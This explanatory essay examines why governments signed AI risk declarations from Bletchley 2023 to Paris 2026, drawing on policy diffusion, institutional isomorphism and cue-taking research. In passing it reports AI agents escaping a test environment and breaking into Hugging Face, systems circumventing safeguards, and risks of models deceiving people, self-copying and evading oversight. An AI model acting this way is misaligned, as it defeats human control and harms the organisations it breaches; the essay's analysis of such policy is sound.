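# Why governments endorsed catastrophic AI risk: policy diffusion, elite cues and the Bletchley Declaration

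## What have governments said about catastrophic risk from AI?

The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Delegates from 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official text published by the UK government, covers economic opportunity, bias, privacy and many other subjects. In its one sentence about disaster, the governments affirmed a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the strongest capabilities of the most advanced AI models.

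As host, the UK government (2023) announced the declaration as a "world-first agreement" on the day itself, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded "a shared consensus" on the opportunities and risks of AI. But the published list of 29 authorities doesn't show whether each had studied the matter and come to the same conclusion, or whether one government had formed a view and proposed a sentence that the other 28 saw no reason to refuse.

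The declaration's sentence on catastrophe is also narrower than many readers took it to be. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the signatories had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The governments did not mention humanity as a whole, and they gave no probability or date. Just before that sentence, they wrote that the capabilities in question "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A government could have signed in good conscience even if it put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand.

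### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and future models that exceed them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions and summarising documents. The governments at Bletchley defined the term in much the same way, but also included specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The models covered by the definition change as the technology advances, so in 2023 the governments were speaking partly about models that nobody had yet built.

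*Catastrophic risk* here means the risk of very large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from loss of human control over it. For example, a terrorist group could misuse a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control happens when a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. No joint text from the period specifies how many deaths or how much financial loss would make harm catastrophic.

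A *declaration* is a statement that governments publish jointly. The declarations discussed here create no legal duties. An *endorsement* is a government's signature or official statement accepting a claim about risk, whether or not the government has checked the claim. An *independent assessment* is a state's own examination of the risk, using people and evidence that do not merely repeat another endorser's source. For example, a ministry that agrees with the summit host's briefing paper after reading it has only endorsed a claim, but it would be making an assessment if its own specialists tested a model and could have reached a different conclusion.

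### The joint texts, 2023 to 2026

Two days before the Bletchley Declaration, the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), which welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code, named after the G7's 2023 negotiations on AI, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build advanced AI. It lists dangers as things for developers to test for, so the leaders acknowledged the risks only indirectly.

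South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which doesn't mention severe or catastrophic harm. A day later, the ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They named as severe risks models that help with chemical and biological weapons, deceive people or copy themselves without permission.

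The next two summits drew many more countries and focused much less on catastrophe. France held one in Paris in February 2025, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published its closing statement with the list of signatories. India held the other in New Delhi in February 2026, and it closed with a declaration on access to AI, skills, energy and growth (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Control of AI became the main subject again on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). Seven weeks later, heads of government and company chiefs jointly signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

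| Date | Text | Published by | Endorsers | Key phrase on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | Leaders of 7 countries | "chain reaction with considerable negative effects that could affect up to an entire city" |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK government | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
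| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | UK government | 10 countries and the EU | "the broad range of risks from AI" |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Prime Minister of Canada | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
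| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | AI Impact Summit | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "potential security aspects" |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Office of the President of Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission | "serious risks to safety and security" |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris declaration | Dutch government | 9 governments and 9 companies | "model misalignment, including loss of control" |

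The word "catastrophic" occurs in only one of these eight texts, the Bletchley Declaration. The two texts with the most endorsers, 58 and 87 countries, do not mention catastrophe. Forty-one countries have endorsed at least one of four texts that refer to catastrophic harm, severe risk or the need to keep AI under human control: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Call and the Paris declaration of 2026. Canada is the only country that has endorsed all eight texts.

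The Call has 22 signatures but represents 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one signature is the European Commission president's. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave the figure as 21 countries; either another country had joined or Finland was counted twice. For New Delhi, Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations, while the list in the table has 89.

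The lists of signatories for the Paris declaration of 2026 differ more. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news item relaying a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society bodies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are missing. The office added that the text remained open to new signatories, which may account for the difference.

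A government's absence from a statement is as hard to interpret as its signature. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement of February 2025, but it contained no claim about catastrophic risk for them to reject. According to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025), discussion of AI risks was a sideline at the summit. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* called the reason "not entirely clear" and suggested that Beijing might be wary of rules it saw as Western. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent from the Call. All six had accepted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence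 on catastrophic harm in 2023, and none is known to have withdrawn from it.

### What a signature records

Signing a non-binding text shows that a government was willing to be associated with its wording at the time. It doesn't show that the government assessed the risk, which would require a method and evidence and could show that the danger is small. Officials usually use diplomatic channels to decide whether to sign, and the European Union's papers show how quickly they can do so.

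EU member states received the statement for the Paris summit of February 2025 as a finished text "to be adopted" at the meeting, in the words of the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They voted in writing on whether the European Commission should endorse it for the Union. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the vote opened on 5 February and closed the next day, four days before the summit began, with every delegation in favour. Italy attached the only reservation, about a proposed platform for public-interest AI.

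A year later, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of the New Delhi text circulated on 10 February, had the placeholder "1- A, 2- B, 3- C" where the endorsing countries would be listed. Its paragraph on security appeared unchanged in the final declaration.

This is weak evidence that governments had done no work of their own. The New Delhi draft was labelled "revised", so somebody had already negotiated over it, and a ministry that knows a subject well can approve a page about it in an afternoon. The documents do show that the procedure did not require an assessment, so a state with no technical staff could cast the same vote as a state with a large one.

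The best account of Bletchley comes from its hosts. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a British minister wrote that participants "learned of the impact and urgency of the key risks" from demonstrations by a British government taskforce and from a discussion paper. He also reported that they differed over which risks should come first. The joint endorsement came before the joint review of the evidence, a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ministers at Seoul six months later had only an interim version of that report.

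The minister was describing his own government's summit, so he had some reason to credit its demonstrations, and delegations from countries with large AI industries already had some knowledge when they arrived. Still, he was describing people who had just received a briefing. Even at Seoul, where ministers used the most detailed wording so far on loss of control, they also asked for more empirical data on the same risks.

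Signing also committed governments to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call of September 2026 is not binding regulation and sets no thresholds or testing regime. The reasons leaders gave in public could be thin too. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quoted Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. This is a sensible argument for joining a common text, but it assumes that the risks exist.

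### Three explanations

One explanation for the agreement is that each government assessed the risk separately and reached the same conclusion. The agreement of 29 signatories at Bletchley would then be impressive, like 29 laboratories reporting the same result. If so, there should be national studies that predate the signing, officials with the skill to carry them out, and some disagreement over details, because people who study a hard question independently seldom describe it in identical words.

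Another possible explanation is **a common reaction to the same events**. Political scientists call such an event a common shock. It moves many governments at once, which can make them look as if they influenced one another when they did not. The obvious candidate for 2023 is the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Brookings dates the increased efforts of American, European, British and Chinese authorities to that release. A later candidate is the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that July that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken in. Governments reacting to the same event may each think for themselves, but they rely on the same facts, so they will all be misled if those facts are misleading.

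The remaining explanation is **copying or cue-taking**. A government copies when it signs because respected governments are signing, or because staying away would look backward. It takes a cue when it adopts the position of a trusted person or group, such as an ally, a famous scientist or a company with inside knowledge, without examining the matter itself. If this explanation is right, there may have been only one or a few independent judgements at Bletchley, which the other signatories repeated. We would then expect the wording of each declaration to depend on the host. The table is consistent with this, since 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries also appear on the New Delhi list, but it is equally consistent with governments keeping their 2023 opinion and signing a later text on other subjects.

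The documents alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. In the Call, the leaders cited recent cases of AI systems circumventing safeguards, and in the next sentence they cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives". The incidents suggest that governments were responding to a common shock, while the warnings suggest that they were following a cue. The explanation may also differ between countries and change over time. A state with capable testers may have assessed the risk itself while its neighbours relied on that state, and a government that followed a cue in 2023 may have built up its own expertise since. The useful evidence is therefore about particular governments at particular dates.

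None of this settles whether the risk is real. If a health ministry with no virology laboratory accepts a warning from the World Health Organization, its belief is true if the warning is. Governments that assess a risk independently can also be wrong. But where their beliefs came from affects how much evidence the number of signatories provides. If 28 governments repeated the judgement of one, the 29 signatures are about as strong evidence as that one judgement, whose strength depends on how well that government assessed the risk.

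## How do policies and official beliefs spread from one state to another?

Social scientists have studied for decades how governments come to adopt the same pension systems, tax rules, smoking bans and investment treaties, a process they call *policy diffusion*. In *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define diffusion as occurring when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decision. The influence may pass directly between governments or through international organisations and private groups.

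Simmons and colleagues treat it as the null hypothesis, or default assumption, that each government decides on its own. If so, a country's income, institutions and domestic politics should be enough to predict what it adopts and when. A researcher who claims diffusion has to show that these domestic factors are not enough.

Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, define diffusion more narrowly, as a process in which governments influence one another without coordinating. Similar outcomes in many countries don't prove that this happened. Delegations at a summit coordinate, so the adoption of the Bletchley text by 29 authorities on one day was not diffusion in this sense. But governments could have influenced one another beforehand, while each was forming its view, and afterwards, before New Zealand joined in October 2024. The founding of national AI safety institutes,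 government-backed bodies that test advanced models, fits the definition more closely because each state chooses its own date.

Most of this research is about policies rather than beliefs. Governments can observe the results of each other's policies. If a city bans smoking in restaurants, its neighbours can soon see whether the restaurants lost customers. A government can learn from another's tests of an AI model, but it can't find out whether AI might cause a catastrophe by watching what happens to countries that sign a declaration saying so, because signing has no effect on whether the belief is true.

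### Learning, competition, coercion and emulation

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews four theories of why policies spread: learning, competition, coercion and emulation (which it calls social construction).

A government learns when evidence from elsewhere changes its beliefs, or its confidence in them. Suppose a finance ministry thinks a new policy has a 20 percent chance of working. A neighbouring country tries it and reports a success, which would happen 80 percent of the time if the policy works and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the ministry should now put the chance at 50 percent. A second, independent success would raise it to 80 percent.

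Real officials seldom have time to learn so systematically. They look at the countries they already know about, or at the most famous success. They can also learn something false, as Simmons and colleagues point out, because new evidence may be misleading or misread. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found an example in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, many of which cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded strongly to evidence that such cuts improved economic performance but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth, because economists had already persuaded them that downsizing was the solution.

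Competition spreads policies when a government stands to lose if a rival moves first. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons studied bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors better legal redress if a host country treats them badly. They found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had already done so. This could happen even if the treaties didn't work, because countries without one lose business to rivals if investors merely believe that a treaty makes a country safer.

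The same study also suggests that one mechanism rarely operates alone. More countries signed in the years when the treaties were most strongly associated with foreign investment, which suggests some learning. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were also more likely to sign, perhaps under pressure. But a shared region, language or colonial history made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that governments copied countries they felt close to.

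Coercion occurs when a stronger state or body attaches rewards or penalties to a policy. In the United States, the threat of losing federal highway funds pushed states into lower speed limits and higher drinking ages, as Shipan and Volden (2008) recall in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. Between countries, the body most often suspected of coercion is the IMF, which attaches conditions to its loans. To show that the IMF coerced governments into adopting a policy, a researcher has to establish that it favoured the policy and that the adopters were especially dependent on its money. Even then, it may be unclear who is pressuring whom, since some governments seem to accept loans precisely because they want an outsider to impose the conditions.

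Simmons and colleagues use "coercion" broadly, to include softer forms of influence such as a powerful country's monopoly on information or expertise. But a government that believes the only available expert has faced no penalty, so its behaviour is closer to cue-taking. The distinction matters for AI because very few governments had seen inside a frontier laboratory in 2023.

A government emulates others when it adopts a policy because the policy looks proper or modern. Between 1950 and 1970, all countries expanded mass schooling, whatever their ideology, political system or level of development. By then, people expected a state to provide schooling. Many states also ratified International Labour Organization treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but David Strang and Patricia Chang found that only the developed countries then spent more on welfare. The others lacked the resources, though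 they may have sincerely accepted the norm when they signed.

Emulation and learning are hard to separate, especially when officials learn from only a few famous cases. Shipan and Volden suggest asking whether a government is paying attention to the policy and its consequences, which indicates learning, or to the other government, which indicates emulation. A child who avoids a stove after seeing somebody burned by it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is emulating.

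### Smoking rules in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden tried to measure all four mechanisms at once. Their data covered the years 1975 to 2000 and all 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. For each city they recorded when it first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a city adopts a rule in a given year if it hasn't already.

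The study measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a local rule of the same kind, because officials have more chance to see how a widespread rule works. It measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city in the state had adopted the rule, and coercion by whether the state had passed its own law and whether that law prevented cities from acting.

Shipan and Volden measured competition by dividing the total population of nearby cities without the rule, out to about ten miles, by the city's own population. This ratio captured the fear that smokers would take their money elsewhere. A small town beside an unregulated city five times its size would score 5, while the city would score 0.2 because it had much less to fear from the town.

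Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of a larger neighbour was short-lived. They had expected this, because a city that wants to look like another has no reason to wait for results. The effects of learning and competition lasted longer. Larger cities were better at learning from others, less afraid of losing business and less likely to imitate. They controlled for differences between cities, which makes it less likely that the results arose only because similar cities made similar choices.

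Shipan and Volden's evidence for learning is limited, because they could not measure how well the rules worked in each city and measured the opportunity to learn instead. They argue that this is reasonable because few cities repealed their rules and health research found that the rules worked. But a city that followed a statewide fashion would look the same in the data. Coercion had the opposite effect to the one in the highway example, because state laws discouraged cities from acting. The tobacco industry lobbied for state laws that would block local ones. When North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before such a law took effect, they passed 89 regulations, compared with 16 in all the years before.

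American cities are not sovereign states, so we should be careful about generalising from them. Still, countries also differ in the size of their governments. A state with a large professional civil service can evaluate what others have done, while a small state may have little choice but to follow.

*Policy Diffusion: The Issue-Definition Stage*, a later study of American smoking policy, comes closer to the spread of beliefs by examining how people in each state described smoking restrictions. Some of the descriptions used in a state could be predicted from how many of the states that influence it had already adopted restrictions. So officials and the public can start to think differently about a problem when other governments act, before their own government has adopted a policy.

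### Why organisations come to look alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell studied organisations rather than policies. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), they asked why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or universities, become similar. They called this tendency *institutional isomorphism*, meaning that institutions take on the same form. Powell had noticed similar conformity among students, who rushed into the bathrooms in colourful clothes before job interviews and came out dressed for business (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*).

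DiMaggio and Powell identified three processes that make organisations more alike. In *coercive* isomorphism, organisations adapt to whoever funds or regulates them. In *mimetic* isomorphism, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that appear successful. In *normative* isomorphism, professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to different employers. They expected organisations to become more alike when they depend on the same source of money, when their goals are ambiguous or their technology is poorly understood, and when professionals dominate the field.

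DiMaggio and Powell left market competition off their list because they thought the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force behind bureaucracy. The normative process also doesn't fit neatly into the four mechanisms of diffusion. If the officials of ten ministries all studied under the same scientists, they may reach the same opinion without watching one another. Political scientists call such a network of recognised experts an epistemic community.

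Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, applied a similar idea to countries. They argued that many features of the modern state come from worldwide models of what a state should be, which international associations and experts develop and promote. They imagined an unknown society being discovered on a remote island. It would soon have a seat at the United Nations and a government with the usual ministries, whether or not it needed all of them.

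If states adopt forms for appearance, their practice may not follow. Meyer and colleagues call this gap *decoupling*. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the concept to describe organisations whose official structure has little to do with their daily work. The welfare treaties are an example. Decoupling doesn't prove emulation, however. A government could assess a risk carefully, found an agency to deal with it, and then fail to fund the agency because of a recession.

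*International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore, 1993) tested this kind of explanation on the national science policy bodies that dozens of states created from the 1950s onwards. A state might need such a body to direct its research if it has many scientists, has a growing economy or faces a military threat. The paper asked whether these conditions predicted when states created these bodies. If need was the reason, states should have acted at roughly similar stages of scientific or economic development.

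States created science policy bodies at very different levels of scientific development and wealth, and some had hardly any scientists to direct. Promotion by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, explained the timing better than these national conditions did. UNESCO had come to regard science policy as a normal responsibility of a state, and its staff encouraged governments to accept the idea and helped them put it into practice.

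Finnemore's test has the advantage of requiring only a measure of need and the dates when states created their science bodies, so nobody has to know what ministers were thinking. But the result depends on how need is measured. A country with few scientists arguably needs a science policy more than a country with many, in which case it would be no surprise if a poor state created a science body early. And even if UNESCO persuaded the states, its advice may have been good.

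### The marks of a diffusion wave

Chile replaced its state pension system with private individual accounts in 1981, and several other Latin American countries adopted versions of the reform in the 1990s. Weyland (2005), in *Theories of Policy Diffusion*, used this case to describe three features of a diffusion wave. The first is an S-shaped curve, in which a few countries adopt the policy, then many do so quickly, and then the rate falls because most of the likely adopters have already done so. The second is regional clustering, because neighbours tend to adopt before distant countries. The third is that different kinds of countries adopt the same model, as when poor Bolivia and much richer Argentina both turned to private pensions.

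The S-shaped curve and regional clusters appear in many other cases. Simmons and colleagues show that the share of countries that were democracies followed such a curve, rising from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000. Privatisation and the opening of capital markets followed similar curves. Democracy also spread in regional clusters, starting with Latin America in the 1970s and reaching Eastern Europe around the fall of the Berlin Wall.

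These marks call for an explanation but don't identify the mechanism. Weyland considered foreign pressure, symbolic imitation, rational learning and mental shortcuts as explanations for the pension wave, and favoured the shortcuts. In his account, officials gave too much attention to a nearby and striking example, drew firm conclusions from its early success, and stayed close to its design. He examined the outside influences separately in *External Pressures and International Norms in Latin American Pension Reform* (2006), because the World Bank had promoted private pensions and could have pushed governments towards them or simply made them respectable.

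Meseguer's model of rational learning, which she applied to developing countries that opened their economies to trade, weakened the case that officials rely on mental shortcuts. Her model also implied that governments would be especially influenced by the experience of neighbours and of countries that had done well. Neighbours often have similar economies, so a careful official has good reason to give their results more weight. We would therefore expect regional clustering whether or not officials think carefully.

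### Galton's problem

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If some had borrowed from others or inherited customs from a common source, Tylor had fewer separate cases than he thought. This became known as Galton's problem, and *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) uses it as the starting point for a theory of policy diffusion.

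Tylor risked treating borrowed customs as independent, and researchers who study diffusion can make the opposite mistake. When many countries opened their economies in the late twentieth century, for example, they may have been responding to the same change in costs rather than imitating each other. Jeffry Frieden and Ronald Rogowski argued that falling transport and communication costs had made closed economies more expensive everywhere.

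Common shocks seldom explain policy changes fully. Geoffrey Garrett and Peter Lange observed that countries facing the same change in costs opened their economies at very different speeds and to different degrees. Domestic politics may explain the variation, as may the example of other countries. Simmons and colleagues add that each government still has to choose how to respond to a shock, and may look to its neighbours when it does.

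Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, modelled governments choosing among policies over two periods. The governments know each policy's ideological position but not, at first, how well it works. In one version, a government learns only from its own experience. In the other, governments also learn from one another's experiments. Both versions produce similar patterns of adoption, so much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that ignored one another. Adam (2015) restates this objection, arguing that states may be solving their own problems independently.

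All three of Weyland's marks could appear even if no state read another's report. Suppose that 30 states face a new problem at the same time, and each runs its own trial of the most obvious remedy. The trials take between one and five years, depending on how well organised the state is. Two states finish in the first year, seven in the second, twelve in the third, seven in the fourth and two in the fifth. The cumulative number of adopters is 2, 9, 21, 28 and 30, which forms an S-shaped curve. If neighbouring states have similar administrations, they will finish at about the same time and form regional clusters. Because all 30 started with the same remedy, rich and poor countries end up with the same policy.

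Researchers can partly distinguish influence between states from other causes of similar change. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward, who studied the spread of democracy, noted that a country's income and education change slowly. Such slow changes don't easily explain why a whole region would become democratic within a few years. Some kind of regional influence is therefore more likely, although a regional shock such as the weakening of Soviet power would also fit. Researchers can also look for behaviour that only makes sense if governments are watching each other. For example, a government that can observe its neighbour's trial has a reason to delay its own and let the neighbour bear the cost.

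These methods have had limited success. Gilardi (2010) judged that scholars had shown that policies diffuse, but that the evidence was usually too ambiguous to separate learning, competition and emulation. Separating them is harder still for official statements about AI, because we have a few dozen governments over a few years instead of 675 cities over a quarter of a century. Statistics will not settle much with so few cases, so we have to examine individual governments and ask what evidence of each mechanism we would expect to find in their records.

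### What to look for in a government's record

Timing is the easiest thing to check. Governments can emulate a policy almost at once, but learning from it takes longer because they need to see its results. A common shock should produce a burst of activity starting at the event, even among countries with little contact.

*Wording* is harder to compare. All signatories of a joint declaration share the same text, so the comparison has to be between national strategies, speeches and laws. Repeated phrases suggest a common source, but they don't show whether anyone checked it.

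The links between the states that adopt a policy are evidence of how it spread. Adoption by trade rivals at about the same time suggests competition, and adoption by countries that depend on one powerful state suggests coercion. Finnemore's test also applies here, since a state that emulates others may adopt a policy for which it has little domestic use.

A government's internal analysis is the best evidence that it assessed an issue independently, but a ministry can easily commission a study to support a position it has already taken. The lack of a published study is weaker evidence that a government made no such assessment, because security agencies rarely publish their work.

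Spending shows whether a government acted on what it signed, but not why. A state may fund an impressive testing institute to attract AI companies, without having any particular view about catastrophic risk.

A policy can persist after the influence that spread it has faded. Shipan and Volden found that a larger neighbour's decision affected other American cities only briefly, but cities rarely repealed the rules once they had them. A government might likewise emulate others in haste and then keep the resulting agency for decades, because abolishing it would be awkward.

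The table sets out what we would expect in each case. The entries on timing and adopters follow the studies fairly closely. The entries on wording and persistence are mostly extrapolations from them. Several mechanisms may have affected the same government, and no single entry is decisive.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Adopters | Internal analysis | Spending | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
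| Independent assessment | Follows the state's own studies, so dates vary | Own terms and estimates, with some disagreement | States with the skills to examine the risk | Predates the decision and could have opposed it | In proportion to the risk the state found | Until its own evidence changes |
| Common shock | Burst soon after one event | Refers to the event, in varying terms | States exposed to the event, whether or not they have close ties | Begins after the event and relies on the same facts | Rises after the event | Fades unless similar events follow |
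| Learning | After results appear elsewhere, often with a delay | Cites foreign results and adapts them | States able to evaluate those results | Reviews foreign evidence, including failures | Rises as the state applies the lesson | Long, unless later results are bad |
| Competition | Soon after a rival moves | Stresses investment, talent and leadership | Close economic or political rivals | Studies of business lost or gained | Goes to whatever attracts companies | As long as rivals keep the policy |
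| Coercion | After a demand or offer, often near a deadline | Close to the stronger party's text | States that depend on the stronger party | Concerns the cost of refusing | Enough to satisfy the stronger party | Until the pressure ends |
| Emulation | Soon after a prestigious state acts | Borrowed phrases with little adaptation | States that look up to the leader, whatever their need | Little, or written afterwards | Small compared with the promises | Attention moves on, though a new body may survive in name |

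## When do officials rely on cues, and when is that reasonable?

Political scientists developed the idea of cue-taking by studying the United States Congress, whose members vote on far more bills than they can read. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, Kingdon interviewed members of the House of Representatives, their staff and lobbyists at length to trace how members made up their minds. Members without a firm view often asked a colleague, usually one who sat on the committee that had handled the bill and who broadly shared their politics. Donald Matthews and James Stimson, who also interviewed members for *Yeas and Nays* (1975), described following trusted colleagues as the normal way to decide.

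Two members who always vote together may simply agree, so later researchers looked for ways to separate influence from agreement. In the California Assembly, each member shares a desk with another. *Where You Sit is Where You Stand* compares deskmates with other pairs over three decades and reports that deskmates voted identically on a sizeable subset of roll calls, even as partisanship grew stronger. But a deskmate isn't necessarily an expert, and Christian Fong's work is better evidence on whether legislators follow expertise. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he studied legislators who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual allies then began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. The friendships hadn't changed, so the likely reason is that the new committee members now knew more.

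Cues matter most on issues that few people are watching. Party leaders tell senators how to vote on the big, divisive questions, but most of the Senate's work is neither divisive nor prominent, and senators sometimes rely on one another's votes for that work (Box-Steffensmeier et al., 2015). Non-binding declarations on AI resemble this routine business in most countries. Cues can also come from someone with a stake in the outcome. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) examined the letters that members of Congress send each other to gather support for a bill, and found that endorsements from well-connected interest groups were a strong cue for members who had little information early in the process.

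John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is about a different kind of cue, the kind that politicians and experts give the public through the news. In Zaller's account, citizens who notice an argument tend to accept it if it fits their political leanings. They rarely meet the person who made it, whereas a legislator can question a colleague in person and stop trusting one who gives bad advice. A minister who hears a famous scientist's warning on the radio is in much the same position as Zaller's citizens.

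### Networks of experts

A government facing a new technical problem may have no staff who understand it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, argued that officials then turn to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. An interest group may have the same values and policy aim, but Haas expected experts, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. In the dispute over whaling, he distinguished the whale scientists from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

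Haas gave two reasons why novelty strengthens these networks. Officials who don't understand a problem can't easily tell what their interests are or who their allies will be, and established procedures may break down. Officials often admit they need help only after a crisis, though experts can cause one by publishing an alarming finding. In one of Haas's cases, damage to the ozone layer, ministers couldn't see the layer or judge the chemistry, so atmospheric scientists had a large part in defining the problem.

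Some officials also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails. So a government's use of expert advisers is poor evidence that it assessed a risk. Haas also warned that an expert community's consensus isn't necessarily true, since its members judge evidence by their own standards.

The researchers who warn of catastrophe from AI are only in part an epistemic community as Haas described it. They have broadly similar values and policy aims, and Haas allowed that a school within a profession, such as the Keynesians among economists, could count as one. But computer scientists disagreed publicly in 2023 about whether the danger was real, and Haas noted that when experts split into camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. By his theory, experts should therefore have less influence over AI policy than they had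 over ozone policy, unless officials heard mainly from one camp. Whether that happened in Britain depends on who briefed the government before Bletchley.

We should also be cautious about the theory of epistemic communities. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that the concept had changed little since 1992 and that most researchers had focused on groups of scientists, often in single cases. A researcher who picks a case because scientists prevailed in it learns little about how often governments ignore scientists.

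### Experiments with real officials

Governments that respond separately to similar problems can appear to be influencing one another. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* points out that this is especially true when governments of the same party serve similar voters. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which information officials receive.

*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in national surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read short descriptions of how other cities had handled zoning or home foreclosures, and could then ask to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against the policy were less willing to do so. Their reluctance shrank when the description stressed that the policy had worked, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. The experiments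 measured officials' interest in learning about a policy, not whether they would adopt it.

Butler and Pereira, in *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?*, describe a way to tell whether officials use a party's endorsement as information or merely imitate their own side. If they merely imitate, learning more about the policy's costs and benefits should not change their preferences. By the same reasoning, a government that relied on an ally's warning about AI because it had no better information should give that warning less weight once its own specialists have tested the models.

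The most detailed experiments took place in Brazil, where mayors control local budgets and much of local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, first recruited 764 municipal officials at conferences. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. The researchers then gave them lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, which they could keep or exchange for the result of a real study. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

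Most officials changed their estimates when they saw a result, moving roughly a third of the way towards it on average, but about a quarter did not move. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though probably not by as much as a fully rational learner would. They gave studies from Jamaica and Colombia no more weight than studies from the United States. This is a little surprising if officials prefer to learn from places like their own, although the researchers had no Brazilian study to show them.

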